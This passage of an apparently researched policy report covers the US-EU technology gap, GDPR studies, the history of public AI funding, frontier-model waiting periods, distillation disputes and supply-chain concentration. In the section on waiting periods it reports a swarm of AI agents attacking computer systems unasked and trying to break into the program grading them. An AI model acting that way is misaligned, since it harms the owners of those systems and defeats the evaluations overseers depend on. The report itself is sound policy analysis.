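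The most influential account of the gap is *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024), a report for the European Commission by Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank. Draghi found that no EU company worth over €100 billion had been founded from scratch in the previous fifty years, while all six American companies worth over €1 trillion had. Excluding the technology sector, European productivity had grown about as fast as American productivity over the previous two decades. Nearly 30% of the European start-ups that reached a value of $1 billion between 2008 and 2021 had moved their headquarters abroad.

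Draghi counted about 100 EU laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators of digital networks, and he thinks they do real harm. But he gives at least as much weight to scarce risk capital, divided markets and an industrial structure that still depends on carmakers.

Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, goes further. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, accepts that Europe is behind but denies that strict digital regulation is the main reason. She points to four other differences, and there is some independent evidence for each:

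- *Fragmented markets.* A new American company can sell to more than 300 million people in one language under mostly similar laws. The IMF's 2024 outlook for Europe estimated that barriers between EU countries have the same effect as a tariff of about 44% on goods and 110% on services. Its method infers barriers from how little countries trade with one another, so it also counts language and habit.
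- *Shallow capital markets.* Draghi reports that EU funds raise 5% of the world's venture capital, compared with 52% in the United States. European firms rely more on banks, which want collateral that a young software company doesn't have.
- *Harsh bankruptcy law.* John Armour and Douglas Cumming (2008), in *Bankruptcy Law and Entrepreneurship*, studied 15 countries from 1990 to 2005 and found more self-employment where failed entrepreneurs could escape their debts sooner. Most self-employed people don't start technology companies, but founders of risky companies have even more reason to care about the cost of failure.
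- *Immigration.* Stuart Anderson (2022) of the National Foundation for American Policy, which favours immigration, found that immigrants had founded or co-founded 55% of America's 582 start-ups worth at least $1 billion. Some of them presumably came because the industry was already there.

Most of these factors are also matters of law. A company that has to learn 27 sets of employment, tax and consumer rules is burdened by regulation, even if none of those rules is specific to digital technology. Bradford therefore gives good reasons to doubt that *digital* regulation explains the gap, but doesn't show that regulation in general was harmless. Her point about fragmentation also supports Thierer's case for a single national rule on frontier models.

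### What the privacy law did

Economists have studied the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, more than any other European digital rule. It took effect in May 2018. It requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, to use personal data, and they can face fines of up to 4% of worldwide sales.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, 2018) compares venture investment in Europe and the United States before and after the law took effect. European start-ups made 17.6% fewer deals a week than expected from the American trend, and raised 39.6% less per deal on average. The study covers only about the first four months under the law, when investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave. It is therefore stronger evidence that the law initially deterred investors than that it permanently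 reduced investment.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left after GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. Many of the apps that left had few users. The drop in new apps matters more, because nobody can tell in advance which apps will become popular, so fewer launches should mean fewer successes. Janssen and colleagues estimate that the law reduced the benefit people get from apps by about a third in the long run. But they had no comparison group of apps unaffected by the law, and Google was also changing its own rules in those years.

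*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer et al., 2024) has the best data on firms. Using seven years of records from a large cloud provider, Demirer and colleagues found that European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than similar American firms after the GDPR took effect. They calculate that the law had the same effect as a 20% rise in the cost of data, a figure that Draghi repeats. The law was meant to cause some of this reduction, since firms that stop storing data they don't need have less data that can be stolen. None of these studies puts a value on privacy, so they measure the law's costs better than its overall effect.

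Small companies probably suffered most. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) studied the outside services that over 27,000 websites used, such as advertising and traffic measurement. In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these services for European visitors. They mostly kept the large suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained relative to smaller rivals. Much of the overall change had faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted in advertising.

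The evidence that the GDPR reduced innovation is fairly strong. But the law applies to any company that serves people in Europe, including American ones, so it disadvantages European firms only because they do more of their business there. It also came much too late to explain the original gap.

### When the gap opened

*The Productivity Gap between Europe and the United States* (Bart van Ark, Mary O'Mahony and Marcel Timmer, 2008) shows that American productivity growth overtook Europe's after 1995. From 1973 to 1995, output per hour grew by 2.4% a year in the fifteen older EU countries and 1.2% in the United States. From 1995 to 2006, it grew by 1.5% a year in Europe and 2.3% in the United States. Over those eleven years, American output per hour rose by about 9% relative to Europe's, before the EU adopted the GDPR, the 2022 laws on online platforms or the AI Act.

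Europe had some digital rules by then. A 1995 directive covered personal data, and a 2002 directive restricted some tracking of internet users. Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker (2011) studied the second directive in *Privacy Regulation and Online Advertising*, using surveys of 3.3 million people, some of whom were randomly chosen to see a banner advertisement. After the directive, European advertisements became about 65% less effective at making people say they would buy the product. The effect didn't appear when Europeans visited websites outside Europe. Rules like this could have hurt European companies that relied on advertising while Google and Facebook were still young. Europe and the United States differed less on liability, because a 2000 directive protected European websites from responsibility for users' posts until the websites knew about them.

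*Americans Do IT Better* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012) compares foreign-owned workplaces in Britain, which were all subject to British law. Those with American owners got more productivity from their computers than those with other foreign owners. Bloom and colleagues trace most of the difference to how the companies hired, promoted and dismissed people. Some of Europe's disadvantage therefore came from management. However, American firms may have learned to manage that way because American labour law let them.

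Light regulation probably helped American internet companies, particularly through Section 230 and the early freedom to use data. It seems to have mattered less than a large single market and plentiful capital. Europe could have adopted the American internet rules in 1996 and still not produced a company like Google.

### AI rules in late 2026

In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Parekh (2026) notes in the newsletter *AI* that both Republican and Democratic states kept legislating. California already requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects the way California carries out this law to influence rules elsewhere.

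Congress has considered replacing state AI rules with federal ones. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and bar states for three years from targeting the development of AI models. A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about advanced AI's dangers. Senate negotiators went further in September. Their draft, described in Stan's (2026) *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, would give companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, while also overriding state laws. Neither draft is much like the 1997 *Framework*. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January, so the next version may leave states more room to regulate.

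The European Union has moved slightly in the opposite direction. Its 2024 AI Act puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, such as software that helps decide whom to hire. An amending law has delayed these duties by 16 months, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that already have safety rules. Companies will still have to manage risks, check their data and arrange human oversight. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, points out that the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI took effect on time in August 2026. The same "simplification" also banned apps that make fake nude pictures of people. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". The delay gives companies more time, but if the rules discourage investment, they may still do so during the delay because investors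 know they are coming.

Nobody has measured what the high-risk rules cost, because they don't apply yet. The Commission estimates a cost of €23,850 to €40,400 for certain systems (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*). A cost of €30,000 is 6% of sales for a company that sells €500,000 a year, but only 0.06% for one that sells €50 million. In an earlier study for the Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues (2021) estimated that a company that needed a new quality-management system would also pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up. Many companies already have one, but start-ups usually don't.

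These estimates are for particular uses of AI and shouldn't be applied to rules for frontier labs. A lab that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model would hardly notice €30,000, and regulation would burden it mainly by causing delays.

### Waiting periods for frontier labs

On 30 November 2026 the head of one of the leading American labs asked Congress to impose such delays. Dario Amodei had called for slower development in September, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements:

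1. Labs would assess the risks of a frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers would check models for dangers such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. The government could block a release or a training run.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside the labs with much the same access as employees, as supervisors do in some banks.
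4. A lab would wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
5. An agency could stop models that reach certain levels of ability without safeguards to match.

Amodei gave two reasons in September. The first was that AI had begun to speed up AI research, which could outrun people's ability to control it. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that summer without being asked to, and had tried to break into the program grading them. Amodei (2026) worries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic damage.

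Anthropic has adopted its own waiting period of only 14 days, and has delayed training its next model from November until at least January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to pressure from competitors and investors. Suppose a lab finishes a better model every 120 days. A 14-day wait keeps the newest model out of its research for 12% of that time, and a 90-day wait for 75%. The lab can keep using the previous model, so it loses only the new model's improvements, but that could still be a lot to give up alone. This is the best argument for a law, since each lab might accept the longer wait if its rivals had to do the same.

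OpenAI's leaders published a similar appeal on the same day, asking for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Parekh notes that they did not specify a role for government or a means of enforcement.

David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". In September he had told the labs that they could slow down on their own. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that he opposed suspending competition law "so you can form a cartel" and said that market pressure and product liability already disciplined the labs.

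Liability works less well for very large disasters. Steven Shavell explained why in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). If a company worth $100 billion takes a 1% risk of doing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion. But the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected loss is $1 billion, and it will take too little care. Sacks also objected in September to an approval process that would replace liability. In his November plan, Amodei says that following the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits.

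Sacks has a better argument about fixed costs. He says large labs can afford tests and audits for a single family of models, but the many small firms that adapt models for business customers can't. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) adds that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that anyone can download and change. The privacy law's effect on suppliers to websites gives Sacks some support, because the law helped Google, at least for a while, though nobody wrote it for that purpose.

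The law's effect depends heavily on which models it covers. In October Sacks attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written, which counted any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as frontier. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his fear that this definition would eventually include most of Silicon Valley. The EU's AI Act uses the same threshold to identify models that may pose a "systemic risk". An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second in training, so reaching 10²⁵ takes about seven million chip-hours. At $2 an hour that costs $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. Sacks is right that a fixed threshold will cover more companies every year as computing gets cheaper. Congress could fix this by raising the threshold regularly, or by also requiring large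 revenues, as California does for its strictest duties.

Even with a better threshold, the plan might help Anthropic by making it harder for new rivals to reach the frontier. But a waiting period is an odd way to protect a leading lab, because the lab with the best model loses the most when that model can't be used for a while. Regulatory capture is a more plausible concern with the audits and tests than with the waiting period.

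### Two views of national strength

Each side says its policy will keep America strong. Sacks co-wrote the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. On this view, the United States leads because many companies can try things quickly, and a slow approval process would give up that advantage to China. Moore says much the same in his article and calls China's central control far inferior to private enterprise. Sacks also thinks the danger is exaggerated, and told CBS News in September, "I think this is becoming a panic".

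Amodei rejects a general pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He thinks a lead is worth little if the leader loses control of what it has built. He also thinks a coordinated slowdown would give the labs time for safety work while America kept its position. He wants the government to seek an agreement with China while keeping export controls on chips.

Whether America can keep its lead despite the waiting periods depends on how far behind China is and why. Suppose Chinese labs are eight months behind and American labs lose 75 days with each new model. If Chinese labs never wait, almost the whole lead is gone after three models. This is the worst case, since American labs could use the time for other research. It also assumes that Chinese labs would keep up their present speed without new American models to learn from. If much of their progress comes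 from training on the outputs of American models, slower American progress would slow them too. A chip shortage would also slow them, so Amodei's plan to slow American labs depends heavily on export controls that keep Chinese labs moving more slowly than American ones.

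## Who paid for modern AI, and does the old record still apply?

Private companies pay for nearly all frontier AI research today, but the ideas behind the models go back to the 1950s, and governments paid for much of the work in between. How much credit governments deserve depends, as it did for chips, on what would have happened without their money. Public money was probably necessary for a step if private sponsors had turned the work down, or if nobody could have sold the result for decades. If companies were doing much the same work at the same time, the step would probably have happened anyway.

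### The perceptron and the first AI laboratories

Today's AI models are *neural networks*, which consist of many simple units joined by connections. Training a network means adjusting the strengths of those connections until it gives good answers. One of the first neural networks was the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo. Light sensors sent signals to randomly connected units, which pushed the machine towards one of two responses. Whenever the experimenter reinforced a response, the units that had contributed to it grew stronger. Rosenblatt (1958) calculated that a perceptron with 200 of these units, after seeing 100 squares and 100 circles, would classify a new shape correctly 85% of the time.

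The laboratory paid for the project itself for over a year before the Office of Naval Research began to support it in July 1957. A physical machine existed by 1960, and *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) gives a Navy contract number for it. So the Navy's grant wasn't necessary for the idea, although it may have been for the machine. But the laboratory earned most of its income from military contracts, so even its own money came largely from the government.

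The field of AI also began with private money. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop that launched the field, and Bell Labs and IBM supported several of the organisers. The Air Force was already paying for nearly all the work on Logic Theorist, an early program that proved theorems. IBM then lost interest, and an internal report from about 1960 advised strongly against broad support for AI.

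In 1962 ARPA, later renamed DARPA, opened an office for computing research. One of its projects at MIT had few specific objectives and was soon spending about $770,000 a year on AI, roughly a hundred times the Dartmouth grant. ARPA remained the main American sponsor of AI into the 1990s. This is good evidence that public money was necessary, because the leading computer company had considered the field and decided not to pursue it. But most of the money went to programs that reasoned with hand-written rules, and today's models did not develop from those programs. ARPA's more lasting contribution was to build up computer science at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, where many later researchers trained.

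### The cuts of the 1970s

In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Defense Department to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to the military. Glickman, in *AI and Tech Industrial Policy*, writes that the amendment and the Nixon administration's demand for applications "decimated" funding for long-term projects. Defence spending on mathematics and computer science reached a twenty-year low in 1975. But the National Research Council found that ARPA's AI money for the three leading universities did not "even diminish much". Both accounts can be right, since those universities could keep their grants while the wider field shrank. Even they had to write more reports and show results sooner.

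Speech recognition shows how a field can survive such changes. From 1971 ARPA spent $3 million a year on systems meant to understand 1,000 spoken words. One at Carnegie Mellon may have met the goal, but nobody had settled the details of the test in advance, so people disagreed about whether the programme had succeeded. ARPA ended it after five years.

Meanwhile, two Carnegie Mellon students, James and Janet Baker, had found that a computer recognised speech better by calculating which words were likely to follow one another than by using rules of grammar. They took this approach to IBM, which kept working on speech after ARPA stopped. In 1982 they started their own company, Dragon Systems, which won the first of several DARPA contracts in 1986. Modern language models also learn to predict the next word, though with far larger networks and far more text.

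Glickman argues that federal money supported AI whenever industry gave up on it. That was true around 1960, but in speech recognition IBM filled a gap that the government had left. The field benefited from having two kinds of sponsor that lost patience at different times.

### Neural networks and reinforcement learning

Neural networks had less support. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a mathematical critique of simple perceptrons, and sponsors mostly lost interest. A 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams revived the subject by showing how to train networks with several layers. The Office of Naval Research and the System Development Foundation helped pay for the work. The foundation was a charity whose money came from the sale of the company that had written the programs for the SAGE air-defence network.

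Hinton moved to Toronto in 1987, partly because he disliked relying on American military money. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which gets much of its funding from Canadian governments, gave him a post and in 2004 started a small programme on neural networks, which he led. The programme brought together researchers such as Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Yann LeCun in New York when many of their colleagues thought the approach was a dead end.

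Canada provided a small share of the support and spent it unusually well. At Bell Labs, LeCun had built networks that read handwritten cheques, and Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland developed networks for sequences such as speech. DARPA began a deep learning programme in 2009. But few private sponsors were interested between the late 1990s and about 2010, so public money of some kind was probably necessary in those years.

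Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, has a similar history. In the late 1970s the Air Force paid for a project at the University of Massachusetts where Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton began to develop the modern theory. No company could have expected to sell the results soon. Private research followed in the 1990s, when IBM built a program that learned to play backgammon nearly as well as the best humans. After 2010 DeepMind, a privately funded London start-up, took the method much further. AI companies now use it to train language models to follow instructions and solve mathematical problems.

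### Pictures, games and the transformer

By the late 2000s neural networks needed more data and faster computers. Fei-Fei Li, then at Princeton, began collecting millions of labelled photographs for a database called ImageNet. By her own account, reviewers turned down her federal grant applications, and one thought it shameful that Princeton would study the subject. The 2009 paper that introduced ImageNet lists grants from Google and Microsoft for her work, and a National Science Foundation grant among the support for one of her colleagues. She took her categories from WordNet, an English dictionary for computers that the Navy and other federal agencies had helped fund. So the government had helped pay for WordNet, an important part of the project, but was slow to see the value of ImageNet itself.

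The fast computers used for AI grew out of chips made for video games. A game must calculate the colours of millions of points on a screen at once, so Nvidia's graphics chips had many small processors working in parallel. This design also suits training a neural network, which consists mostly of simple calculations that can be done at the same time. But early graphics chips were awkward to use for anything except graphics. In 2004 Ian Buck and his colleagues at Stanford published Brook, a language for programming them more generally. DARPA, the Energy Department and several companies, including Nvidia, funded the work. Buck joined Nvidia and led the development of CUDA, the software that most AI researchers came to use.

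Some of the money here was public, but it probably wasn't necessary. Nvidia had an obvious interest in finding new uses for its chips and was already supporting the research. Gamers also gave it large early orders, as the Air Force had done for Texas Instruments. Nvidia is one of the best counterexamples to the idea that a new kind of chip needs a government customer, although government customers had already helped build the chip industry when Nvidia started.

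In 2012 Hinton and two students combined these pieces and trained a neural network on ImageNet's contest photographs for less than a week, using two gaming graphics cards. Its five best guesses left out the correct label for 15% of the test pictures, compared with 26% for the nearest rival. Technology companies then began to hire neural network researchers in large numbers.

Private money paid for most of the later steps. In 2017, eight researchers, nearly all at Google, published the *transformer*, the network design behind today's language models. It lets a model weigh the relevance of every word in a passage to every other word. The transformer built on attention, a method that Bengio's group in Montreal had developed for translation in 2014 with Canadian public money. Google had its own reasons to want better translation and needed no grant for its work. The very large training runs that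 followed also relied on private investment, such as the $1 billion that Microsoft put into OpenAI in 2019.

This history makes public funding look wiser than it was, because it covers only the work that led to today's models. Federal spending on AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, and most of it went to other approaches, whose cost should also be counted. Still, the 1988 budget was roughly $700 million in today's money, less than 1% of private investment in American AI in 2024. If all those years of grants brought modern AI forward by even a year, they were cheap by commercial standards.

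### When companies outspend the government

In the 1960s the federal government paid for most American research and development. Companies now spend about $700 billion a year on it, over three times as much as government and higher education together. The difference is larger in AI. Based on CSIS figures, private AI investment in 2024 was about 33 times the 2025 federal budget for non-defence AI research. Not all of that investment is research, but doubling that federal budget would raise the combined total by only about 3%.

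A grant to train a frontier model would mostly pay for work a company was going to do anyway. The high returns that economists have found for public research don't apply to such a grant, because those returns came from funding that went largely to work companies weren't doing.

Industry also now draws AI researchers away from universities, the reverse of Kealey's fear that public science takes the best people out of industry. In 2011, new American and Canadian doctoral graduates in AI went to universities and companies in about equal numbers. By 2022, around 70% went to companies and 20% to universities. Larger grants can't easily keep researchers in universities when companies are willing to pay them millions of dollars.

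Frontier labs also publish less than they used to. Google described the transformer in enough detail for others to build one. In 2023 OpenAI declined to disclose the size, training data or computing budget of GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Secrecy gives a lab a stronger reason to do research because it keeps more of the value, but other people learn less from each dollar the lab spends. That weakens the case for subsidising the labs and strengthens the case for funding people who will publish.

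### What companies still neglect

Nelson and Arrow's argument still applies to ideas that take a long time to pay off. Rosenblatt's project won Navy support in 1957, and neural networks became a large business only after 2012. A company that requires a return of 10% a year would pay only about $5 million today for a guaranteed $1 billion in 55 years. It would pay even less if the patent expired before then. AI may shorten the wait by speeding up research, which would give companies more reason to fund such ideas themselves.

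University researchers also lack computing power. In 2024 The Washington Post reported that Stanford's language research group had 68 graphics chips, while Meta planned to own 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Universities can answer many questions about how models work without matching Meta's computing power, by studying small models or ones that companies have released. But if only the companies can examine the most capable systems, outsiders can't check what the companies report. Public compute is useful mainly for such independent work and for teaching, and much less for training another frontier model.

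Safety research is a more complicated case because labs have some reason to fund it. Suppose a method for detecting deceptive answers costs $10 million to develop. It would save each of five labs $4 million in expected losses and save the public $50 million. No lab would pay for it alone. The five could profitably share the cost, as SEMATECH's members did, but they might not agree, or might want to keep the results from other companies. If the government pays the $10 million, the labs and the public get $70 million in total benefits. In practice, labs publish a good deal of safety work without a subsidy, partly because their researchers care about it, so the government should look for work they are leaving out.

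Shared tests have the best historical support. When DARPA returned to speech recognition in 1984, it agreed on the tests with the researchers in advance, to avoid another argument about whether they had succeeded. DARPA and the National Bureau of Standards then held annual evaluations, which attracted AT&T and groups from Britain and France as well as DARPA's own contractors. Everyone could see which methods worked, and the best ones spread quickly into products. The National Research Council adds that the tests may have discouraged unusual approaches.

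Frontier models need shared tests even more, since a lab that tests its own model has an interest in the result. Tests are also cheap compared with models. Together, these needs could justify spending several times the present federal budget for AI research, but they don't require the government to build AGI.

### Who gains from open research

A country that pays for research may not be the one that profits from it. In 2013 Google bought the company that Hinton and his two students had formed, reportedly for $44 million. DeepMind, which Google bought the next year, hired several people who had worked with Sutton in Alberta. The United States complains that foreigners exploit its discoveries, but in this case American companies earned most of the money from Canadian research, while Canada gained a strong research community.

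The current complaint is about *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In a joint advisory in September, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American labs' models on an industrial scale. The agencies allege that the six companies took billions of tokens, the pieces of words that models process, often through resellers that hid who was asking. They call distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy, and they call DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data. DeepSeek itself had said that the figure left out earlier research and experiments.

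The advisory gives few details that outsiders can check, and one of them looks wrong. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but then their dates are wrong.

China's Commerce Ministry replied that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in a Chinese state newspaper, that the ministry threatened to retaliate and had earlier claimed that many American companies distil Chinese models too. The ministry is right that the technique is common and legal, but using a model that its maker has given away differs from using disguised accounts to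 get around a seller's terms. In private talks in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitment.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents that shows how cheap distillation can be. Researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve one of Alibaba's models. The cost was a far smaller share of the original than the 65% Mansfield found for copying ordinary products, though the researchers copied only some of o1's skills. They warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

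An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up so far. Two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. *Two Loops* (2026), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, lends their view some support. It credits Chinese labs with advances in model design and training that are now industry standards. Distillation alone would not have produced those advances. American labs could get better evidence by blocking the disguised accounts and seeing whether Chinese progress slows.

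### Chinese models in American companies

Some of the benefits come back to the United States, because Chinese labs release many of their models as open weights. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint investigation of American companies that use Chinese models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives some of the details. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. The coding company Anysphere built its leading model, Composer 2, on a model from Moonshot AI, and the connection became public only after an independent developer worked it out.

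Airbnb and DoorDash paid the Chinese developers nothing. If those developers did train on American models, American customers are now getting some of the value back for free. American labs lose sales, but economists otherwise like this kind of spillover.

The two committee chairmen, both Republicans, see it as a trap. They compare the models to Huawei's telephone equipment. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen say Chinese developers are making heavy losses with state support, and that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. They also warn that a model can have faults that ordinary tests miss.

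The evidence of dependence is mixed. DoorDash thought it would need six months to replace one model inside a larger system, but could drop most of the others almost immediately. A company can keep running a model it has downloaded, whatever the developer does later, though it may lose access to better versions. Hidden faults are a stronger reason for concern than dependence, especially in power stations and defence work.

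The complaint about losses and state support resembles the American charge of dumping against Japanese chipmakers in the 1980s. Minimum chip prices then hurt American computer makers, and a general ban on Chinese models would likewise hurt the American companies that use them. Experts quoted in *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (Global Times, 2026) make the same point, although the Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and has an interest in making it. The chairmen propose something narrower. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and require a list of the models inside a product. Most companies could still choose to use Chinese models.

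They also want an American programme to develop open-weight models. This would fit the market-failure argument well, since a company that gives a model away can't charge most of the people who benefit. But the House Homeland Security Committee warns that anyone can strip the safeguards from a capable open-weight Chinese model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The same would be true of an American one. The programme would be safest if it kept to models that are useful to business and universities but not much help to an attacker.

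### Where the supply chain is narrow

People who want the government to secure America's position in AI usually talk about models, but the supply chain is much narrower further back. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures each stage with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use:

HHI = 10,000 × Σ sᵢ²,

where sᵢ is the market share of each firm or country. Four equal firms give 2,500 and a single firm gives 10,000. American authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

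| Stage | Leading share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% (largest provider) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three firms) | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three firms) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 |

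The figure for models is probably too low. It comes from OpenRouter, whose customers have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch between models, so it leaves out the millions of people who use only ChatGPT. The table also switches from firms to countries at gallium. Model development is concentrated by country too. In 2025 Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in Akimitsu's sample and American ones released 68, which gives an index of about 4,000. But memory, packaging and lithography are all measured by firm, so there is little doubt that chipmaking is more concentrated than the market for models.

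A dominant supplier of a minor material can do little harm by raising its price. If gallium makes up 0.1% of the cost of a chip, doubling its price raises the chip's cost by 0.1%. But if chipmakers can't get any gallium, they can't make the chip. China banned exports of gallium to the United States in 2024, so this is a real risk. A small stockpile would cover a short interruption, but a long interruption would require new production.

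Other countries could build their own plants, because the concentration has little to do with geology. China dominates mainly because it built the plants it has. Gallium is a by-product of making aluminium and has no mines of its own. Rare earth processing is more concentrated than rare earth mining, with an index of 8,100 against 5,054.

Akimitsu's figures therefore support industrial policy more strongly in materials and chipmaking than in models. Private companies already compete hard to build models, while no single buyer of gallium would pay for a refinery that protects everybody else. But the figures only show where a failure would do the most damage, not whether a particular refinery is worth its cost. The projects Cohen and Noll studied show the risk of building expensive plants before anyone knows whether they will be needed.

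### Is speed the right goal?

Nearly all these proposals assume that America should stay ahead of China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." Critics object that speed is the wrong goal for a technology that could cause a catastrophe. The returns that economists measured after the war came mostly from products like medicines and electronics, which were usually better to have sooner. If faster AI research makes a disaster more likely, a high return in GDP is no longer enough to justify the speed.

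A race can leave both sides worse off. Suppose finishing first is worth 100 to a country and finishing second is worth 40, and that a catastrophe would mean a loss of 500 for each country. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning, and the risk of catastrophe is 2%. A country that rushes adds 20 percentage points to its chance of winning and 2 points to the risk. It expects to gain 12 from the better chance and lose 10 from the extra danger, so it rushes. The other country rushes for the same reason. Their chances are then even again, but the risk is 6%, and each is worse off by 20 than if both had been careful.

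Americans have also raced against a lead that did not exist. Fear of a German atomic bomb drove the Manhattan Project. By late 1944 Allied investigators had learned that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the work went on, and Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist known to have resigned on moral grounds. Around 1960 many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961 satellite photographs showed that it had only a handful, but the United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The orders that helped the chip industry so much came from the Minuteman programme.

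The usual reply is that China won't stop just because America does. If American labs slowed down alone, the danger might come from a Chinese lab instead, and the United States would have less influence over how that lab handled the risk. Chinese progress is also much easier to observe than Soviet missiles were, since anyone can download many Chinese models. A mistaken belief about a rival can also become true later. By about 1970, the Soviet Union did have more long-range missiles than the United States.

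A lead could also make everyone safer if the leader used it to prepare defences, but recent experience suggests there may not be much time. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American lab's finding that an open-weight model from Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that five months earlier had been thought too dangerous for general release. If American labs' advances spread this quickly, going faster means everyone gets the dangerous ability sooner, and defenders still have only a few months to prepare.

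The reply is a strong argument against one country slowing down alone, but a much weaker one against both slowing down by agreement. In the example, each country would gain 20 if both promised to be careful and each could check that the other was keeping its promise. Checking would be hard, but it would help that a handful of companies make nearly all the most advanced chips and could track where large numbers of them go. That advantage will shrink as Huawei makes more of its own chips and developers learn to train good models with fewer chips.
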